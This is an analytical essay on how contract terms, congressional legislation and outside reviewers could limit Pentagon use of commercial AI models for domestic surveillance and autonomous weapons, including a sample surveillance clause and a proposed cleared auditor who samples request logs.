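A flat prohibition is the easiest term for the public to understand, and it does not change when the law does. Anthropic's two limits, on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, were flat prohibitions. The drafters still have to define "mass" and "fully autonomous", and they cannot foresee every case. A prohibition is therefore most useful for things that neither side expects to want. OpenAI says the Pentagon told it that mass domestic surveillance was illegal and that the Pentagon had no plans to conduct it. If so, the Pentagon gives up very little by agreeing to a ban.

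A developer can instead tie the contract to the law as it stands on a certain date, so that a later president or Congress cannot loosen the terms. OpenAI says its contract does this for both surveillance and weapons. But in the passages it published, only Directive 3000.09 has a date, and it appears in a sentence about testing. The surveillance passage names several laws and refers to "applicable" Pentagon directives, which most naturally means whichever directives apply at the time. The parties could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that says every reference to a law or policy means the version in force on 27 February 2026, or a stricter later one.

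Tying a contract to the law as of a fixed date also preserves that law's gaps. A contract that permitted everything legal in February 2026 would let an agency buy location data for as long as the contract lasted. That is why OpenAI needed its separate amendment.

A contract can let the government request exceptions case by case, which suits uses planned months ahead. For example, a developer could have ten working days to object to a proposed use in a weapon before the Pentagon could go ahead. That procedure is too slow when a missile will land in 90 seconds. For such emergencies, the contract can exempt a whole category of use in advance, as Anthropic says it offered to do for missile defence, or let a government official decide and explain later.

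Cleared developer staff can help only if the contract lets them do more than keep the system running. They need the right to read a sample of requests and to report a suspected breach to someone outside the office responsible, with some protection from being sent home for reporting it. The contract could also let them send their employer an unclassified statement every three months saying whether the Pentagon had kept to the limits. The developer's chief executive would then know, without learning any secrets, whether the company could honestly repeat its promise.

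The GSA clause's limits on access to audit logs are a sensible way to keep a developer from exploiting an agency's secrets, but they would also stop the developer from checking for misuse. The March draft required tools for recording how a system processed government data, and summaries of the steps it took to reach an answer. It classed those logs as government data, which the developer's staff could view only when strictly necessary to run the system or respond to an incident. The June revision kept limits on human access. An independent inspector could read the logs instead, provided the contract bars the agency from deleting them for several years.

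Exit terms have to address both the Pentagon's fear that a supplier will leave suddenly and the developer's fear that it will be unable to leave at all. The irrevocable licence in GSA's March draft would have favoured the government, since a developer that discovered a breach could not have withdrawn the licence before the contract ended. OpenAI's right to terminate favours the developer, at least as written.

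A long notice period could satisfy both sides. The Pentagon needed about 195 days to move most of its classified work off Claude. A contract might require a developer that wants to leave to give roughly 200 days' notice, keep the model running and help with the transfer. In return, the Pentagon would agree not to designate the developer a supply-chain risk for leaving. If the developer was leaving because the Pentagon had breached the contract, the Pentagon would have to stop the forbidden use immediately but could continue its other uses during the notice period.

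Replacing a model takes time and testing. The March draft asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new version, or 15 days with a minor one, before removing the old version. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private companies copy the structure of GSA's final clause, which combines notice of a change, access to the new model, and testing by the buyer. The Pentagon could use such a period to check a new model for unwanted refusals.

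### A two-sentence limit on surveillance

A short example shows how far wording can go. Suppose a developer proposed this term to the Pentagon:

> The Department shall not use the Model to identify, track or profile more than 100 people in the United States in any month without their consent, unless a court has approved the surveillance of each person. This limit applies whatever the source of the data and even if the law would otherwise permit the use. If lives are in immediate danger, the Department's general counsel may suspend the limit for up to 72 hours, and must inform the inspector general within one day.

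The number 100 is arbitrary, and the parties could negotiate it. The words "without their consent" allow the Pentagon to vet people who apply for security clearances. The term protects everyone in the United States, so nobody has to check a person's citizenship to know whether the limit applies.

One clear violation would be an agency buying phone location records and asking the model to name all 3,000 people who attended a protest. The first sentence forbids this even if the agency bought the records legally. OpenAI's amendment should forbid it too, unless a lawyer reads "consistent with applicable laws" as allowing it. A bare any-lawful-use clause would let the agency's own lawyers decide.

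A different purchase is harder to judge. The agency suspects that foreign spies are watching submarines, so it buys the movements of 40,000 phones seen near a naval shipyard, with no names attached. The model searches for phones that also visited a particular consulate and finds 60. The agency identifies only the owners of those 60 phones, a number below the limit.

The Pentagon could say that the model tracked phones and identified 60 people. The developer could answer that following a person's phone all day is tracking that person, and that the model did so 40,000 times. The drafters could settle this by defining whether a phone counts as a person, but either choice has a drawback. Counting phones as people would block a plausible search for spies, while not counting them would let the agency follow everyone in a city without naming them and then identify the people carrying 100 of the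 phones each month.

Phone records are probably "identifiable" information under OpenAI's wording, so the parties would instead argue about whether the agency running the same search was deliberately tracking Americans or only looking for foreign spies among them. An inspector can check a numerical limit more easily than an intention, but the limit will sometimes block a search that most people would support.

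The agency might learn that someone carrying a bomb has boarded one of several trains, and ask the model to identify 2,000 passengers from their phones. Under the sample term, the general counsel can suspend the limit in minutes without calling the developer, which resolves Michael's complaint. The passages OpenAI has published contain no emergency exception, so its contract appears stricter in this case.

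The second sentence does not stop the general counsel from suspending the limit again after 72 hours, so a determined official could keep it suspended indefinitely. The drafters could require a judge's approval for any second suspension over the same danger. They could also require the Pentagon to tell the developer once a year how many times it had suspended the limit, which would not reveal whom it was looking for.

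## Whether legislation and outside oversight can settle it

A surveillance limit in one developer's contract binds the Pentagon only when it uses that developer's model. Officials who found the limit inconvenient could run the same search on a competitor's model. A statute would cover every model the Pentagon uses, and would stay in force when a company changed owners or the department got a new secretary. Many legislators and researchers therefore want the limits set by Congress rather than by a company or the department that wants to use the model.

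### The case for Congress

Human control of autonomous weapons has supporters in both parties. On 17 July 2026, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett introduced a House bill on the subject. Beyer said no machine should have the power to decide on its own to kill a person, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Vice President JD Vance said much the same to Air Force cadets in May, while his administration was in court with a company that had refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare.

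Research institutes want binding rules too. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, Ayoub (2026) warns that the Pentagon is adopting new technology "at breakneck speed" and that doing so without safeguards could endanger civil liberties and lives. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* asks Congress to put such safeguards in the annual defence bill.

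A statute would answer each side's best objection to the other. Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" would not apply to rules set by Congress. And if Congress put the main parts of Directive 3000.09 into law, the Pentagon could no longer rewrite them by itself. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, suggest that Congress consider doing so, perhaps leaving the Pentagon some room to depart from the rules for good reason.

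A statute would also remove much of the commercial disadvantage of setting limits. Anthropic lost its classified work to companies that accepted terms it had refused. If the law forbade a use for every model, no developer could win a contract by agreeing to it, and clauses allowing any lawful use would no longer cover it once the law took effect.

### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress legislates on military AI mostly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), one of the few bills it passes every year. The provisions already in force mostly require the Pentagon to plan and report. Under the 2026 act, for example, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days of waiving the senior review of an autonomous weapon. The notice must be unclassified and must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected length. An earlier act requires yearly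 reports until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. The 2026 act also requires each intelligence agency to track the safety and lawfulness of its AI systems, as Lawfare points out.

None of these provisions forbids a use of AI. The drafts for 2027 go further.

| Provision | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 act, section 1061 | Notice to Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09 | Law |
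| 2026 act, section 1533 | A common framework for assessing AI models, then assessments of major systems | Law; deadlines in June 2027 and January 2028 |
| 2027 Senate text, section 1647 | Commanders must be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system" | Committee approved it in June 2026 |
| 2027 Senate text, prohibitions | No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons; no lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment"; no tracking or profiling of people in the United States | Committee approved them in June 2026 |
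| 2027 House text, section 1524 | A new Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons within a year, also covering AI that influences targeting | In the House's bill of July 2026 |
| H.R. 9729, the Beyer bill | "Human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses; for five years, a check of each target against a source not produced only by AI | Introduced in July 2026 |

The Senate's prohibitions come closest to Anthropic's two limits. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes them as the committee's first attempt to regulate the subject. If they became law, they would affect surveillance most. A ban on tracking and profiling people in the United States would make it unlawful for the Pentagon to compile files on Americans from purchased records, the example Amodei gives. An any-lawful-use clause would then exclude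 nearly the same conduct as Anthropic's surveillance limit.

That depends on how broad the ban is. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes it as covering "certain domestic surveillance activities", and the Arms Control Association found the committee's text less specific on this subject than the rival Democratic bills. The provisions also govern only the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so the FBI and the border agencies could still use AI in ways the ban forbids to the military.

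The Senate text would settle much less about weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase Directive 3000.09 already uses. An officer who sends drones into a valley for two hours, watches them and can call them back would probably meet that requirement without approving any individual strike. Anthropic's limit would still be stricter than the law, and the Pentagon would still have a reason to object to it. The text would improve on the directive because officials could not repeal the requirement by themselves. According to Just Security, the Senate's three prohibitions also have no waiver, unlike the same three in Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill. Basumallik and colleagues add, however, that the Senate text does not make clear whether the directive's own waiver process would survive.

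U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, is stricter. If an unmanned weapon lost its radio link, it could attack only targets that a person had already selected. That would rule out a drone that chooses its own targets once the enemy has jammed it. The bill also makes a "designated commander" accountable for every attack or class of attacks, but defines that person as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system, who could be a general with no knowledge of the strike.

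Exceptions weaken some of the other bills. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would not restrict systems used for so-called defensive purposes, a label that a military can apply to many attacks. Some of the experts who spoke to Responsible Statecraft feared that such workarounds could make the legislation ineffective.

On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, drawn from the committee's June version and the bill the House passed on 22 July. Both chambers still had to approve it and the president had to sign it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also covers shipbuilding, water projects and forests. Negotiators on such a broad bill can trade away a limit on AI for something unrelated, and the Senate's prohibitions will take effect only if they are in the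 version that becomes law.

In October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reported on a separate bill that would direct the defence secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The bill would help the Pentagon monitor the commercial models it already uses, whereas a developer's difficulty is that it cannot see what the Pentagon does with its model.

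Congress has paid less attention to supply-chain-risk designations. Just Security compares six Senate bills on military AI and describes nothing in them that would narrow the power Hegseth used against Anthropic. Congress could narrow it with a short amendment, either by adding to section 4713 that a restriction is not manipulation if the supplier disclosed it before the sale, or by copying the word "adversary" from section 3252. The Pentagon could still buy elsewhere. Without some such change, a developer whose limits are stricter than the new law would run the same risk of exclusion as before.

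### The United Nations decision

Governments at an arms conference in Geneva also agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

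The conference works by consensus, so a single government can block the result. The experts' two years end in late 2028, and a binding text would take effect only after countries ratified it. It would also cover only weapons, and not anything Anthropic wanted to prevent inside the United States.

### Whether the law can keep up

Critics of legislation can point to the deadlines in the 2026 act. Section 1533 gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to write its assessment framework and until January 2028 to apply it to its major AI systems, about two years after the act became law. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude in 195 days. At that speed, it could replace its main model three times between the act becoming law and the January 2028 deadline.

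The definition of a major system also has a gap. It covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, and a planning cell of 40 officers could use a very powerful model without reaching that number. Basumallik and colleagues think some of the riskiest systems may have few users.

Rules about technology become outdated when they name a specific technique. Slotkin's bill avoids this in its waiver for autonomous weapons, which is available only if the system makes no more errors than trained people doing similar work, a test that would mean the same thing in 2030 as in 2026. Basumallik and colleagues propose instead that detailed laws expire after one or two years unless Congress renews them. Renewal would give the military a regular chance to explain what had gone wrong, but it would also let a safeguard lapse through neglect, as Section 702 did in June.

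In Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), Eric Wesley, a retired lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, a defence executive, argue that a law could also lead to deaths if it required human approval at the wrong moment. They imagine an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to confirm a target that the system has already identified. His click may reassure the public without adding any judgement. They would rather have a commander set the area, time, type of target and conditions for stopping, and then be accountable for the result. They do not think the Beyer bill forbids this, but they worry that officials could turn the bill into a rigid rule.

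Their evidence on accuracy is less convincing. They cite a former Army commander who said soldiers could qualify as tank gunners by identifying 80% of vehicles on flash cards, while experimental algorithms identified about 98.8%. Just Security cites early tests of Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, in which it recognised tanks 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its score fell to 30% in snow. A weapon could therefore beat a soldier in one trial and do much worse than an analyst in another, which is a good reason to require tests in realistic conditions, as the Senate text does.

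The larger omission is in how the bills treat the work before a strike. Most require a person to make the final decision, but Just Security observes that they leave open how much time and information that person needs. In a sworn declaration in June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a government version of Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours" during the war with Iran. That is about one target every three minutes. Checking each one for half an hour would have taken officers 1,000 hours. The House text does better, because it would extend the Pentagon's policy to AI used in planning and target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

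Secrecy is the hardest problem for legislators, because they can forbid a use and never learn that it continues. Members of the intelligence committees knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records. In March 2013 one of them, Senator Wyden, asked the director of national intelligence at a public hearing whether the agency collected data on millions of Americans. The director said it did not, or at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was wrong but could not lawfully say why, because the programme was secret. The public learned of it three months later through Edward Snowden's leaks.

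### Who can look inside a classified network

Several official bodies can already examine secret programmes. Their powers differ a great deal, and recent dismissals and cuts have weakened some of them.

| Body | What it may see | Can it stop a use? | Whom it answers to | Powers and staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed services and intelligence committees | Classified briefings, reports and notices | Only by persuading Congress to change the law or the budget | Voters | Full powers, including subpoenas, but mostly dependent on what agencies report |
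| The Pentagon's inspector general | Most of the department's records | No; it recommends | The defence secretary and Congress | President Trump dismissed the incumbent in January 2025 |
| Ordinary courts | Evidence in the cases that people bring | Yes | Higher courts | Few people can show that an agency watched them |
| FISA court | The government's surveillance applications | Yes, by refusing approval | A special appeals court | No role in purchased data or weapons |
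| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified records on counterterrorism | No; it advises | The president and Congress | One member out of five after dismissals in January 2025; it needs three for a quorum |
| The Pentagon's operational test office | Weapons and their test results | No, though major weapons normally need its tests before full production | The defence secretary and Congress | Hegseth cut it to about 46 staff in 2025 |
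| CAISI | Models that developers submit | No | The commerce secretary | More than 40 assessments by May 2026 |

The inspector general seems well placed to check for misuse because the office already has cleared staff inside the Pentagon, but the law lets the defence secretary block its inquiries into operational plans or intelligence if he thinks national security requires it. Those categories could include both a plan to strike a city and a file on a protest movement. If he blocks an inquiry, he must give Congress his reasons.

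The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent agency that Congress created to review counterterrorism programmes. Its remit would cover a model used to search Americans' messages for terrorists, but probably not one used to find spies or choose targets abroad. Without a quorum, the board cannot open new inquiries in its own name.

The Senate text would have the operational test office check that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Congress can restore the money, but the proposal suggests that the Pentagon does not want much independent testing. CAISI's testers know more about language models, but they examine what a model can do, not what soldiers have asked it to do.

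Congress could not give one of its committees a veto over particular uses. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress can override an executive decision only by passing a law, with the president's signature or over his veto. A committee that learns of a breach may therefore have no lawful way to stop it right away.

### A cleared reviewer

None of these bodies routinely reads what users type into a model on a classified network, and none has a duty to tell the developer anything. Congress could create a reviewer to do both. Suppose it placed one in the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency that works for Congress and whose head the president cannot dismiss. The arrangement could work like this:

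1. The Pentagon records every request, the model's answer and the office that made the request, in a store that users cannot edit. It keeps the records for five years.
2. Every three months the reviewer, who has a security clearance, reads a sample of the records.
3. If a request appears to break the developer's terms or the law, the reviewer asks the office to explain it.
4. The reviewer reports confirmed breaches, with the secret details, to the chair and the senior minority member of the armed services committee in each chamber.
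5. The developer receives one unclassified sentence, which says that the Pentagon kept the terms, that it did not, or that the reviewer could not tell.

The developer needs the reviewer to have a third answer besides yes and no, because an agency might withhold its records. Otherwise, officials would have a reason to argue that a lack of evidence meant yes.

Whether reviewers find misuse depends heavily on how they choose which records to read. If 10,000 analysts each make 20 requests a day, the Pentagon collects about 18 million records in 90 days. Suppose one office uses 500 of those requests to compile files on protesters. A reviewer who read 3,000 records at random would have about an 8% chance of seeing any of the 500.

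A monitor like Claude Gov's would improve the odds. If it flagged one request in 1,000, or 18,000 in all, and caught only 50 of the 500, a reviewer who read 1,000 of the flagged requests would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one of those 50. At five minutes a record, reading both samples would take about 330 hours, which one person could do in three months. The random sample would still be worth reading because it could reveal kinds of misuse that the monitor was not built to recognise.

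The reviewer would find out late. If the office began its files in January, the reviewer might read a flagged request in April and spend two weeks getting an explanation. The office's lawyers might say that the work was legal because the agency had bought the data. The reviewer could accept that and still find a breach, because the contract forbade the work even if the law allowed it. The committees would learn of the breach in May and the developer in July, six months after the first file.

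That delay makes the arrangement tolerable for the Pentagon. Nobody outside the chain of command could interrupt an operation, so a company could not switch off a model in battle, as Michael fears. An officer facing a missile could act at once and explain afterwards. The developer would learn no targets, names or places. The single sentence could still reveal a little, for example if a "no" came just after a famous raid, but an enemy could do very little with it.

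The Pentagon would still object to some of it. Officers who knew that an auditor might read their requests could become too cautious, or do their most sensitive work without the model. The reviewer would also be enforcing terms that a company had written, which Hegseth has already rejected. That objection would disappear only if Congress wrote the terms. Reading records also would not address restrictions that a developer trains into its next model, so the Pentagon would still need acceptance tests for those.

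The main benefit to a developer is that it could truthfully tell the public whether its limits were holding, which Anthropic never could. But if the reviewer answered "no", the developer would not know whether one careless analyst or a whole agency was responsible. The reviewer could also say whether the breach had stopped, which would reveal little secret information, and the developer could then decide whether to give notice under its contract.

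The records would be less useful for reviewing the use of weapons. They could show that an officer asked a model to rank 40 buildings, but not that one of the buildings was a school. To learn that, the reviewer would also need the records of target selection that Schiff's bill and the Senate text require. A drone that carried its own copy of the model might be destroyed along with its log. An agency that held the model's weights could run a second copy on a system that kept no records, so the law would have to forbid unrecorded copies, and the reviewer would need the right to inspect the agency's computers.

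The last weakness is in the committees, where a majority that supported the president might do nothing with the report and the minority member could not lawfully publish the details. The developer could still end its contract after a "no", but the agency would keep the files on the protesters and could keep adding to them with another company's model.
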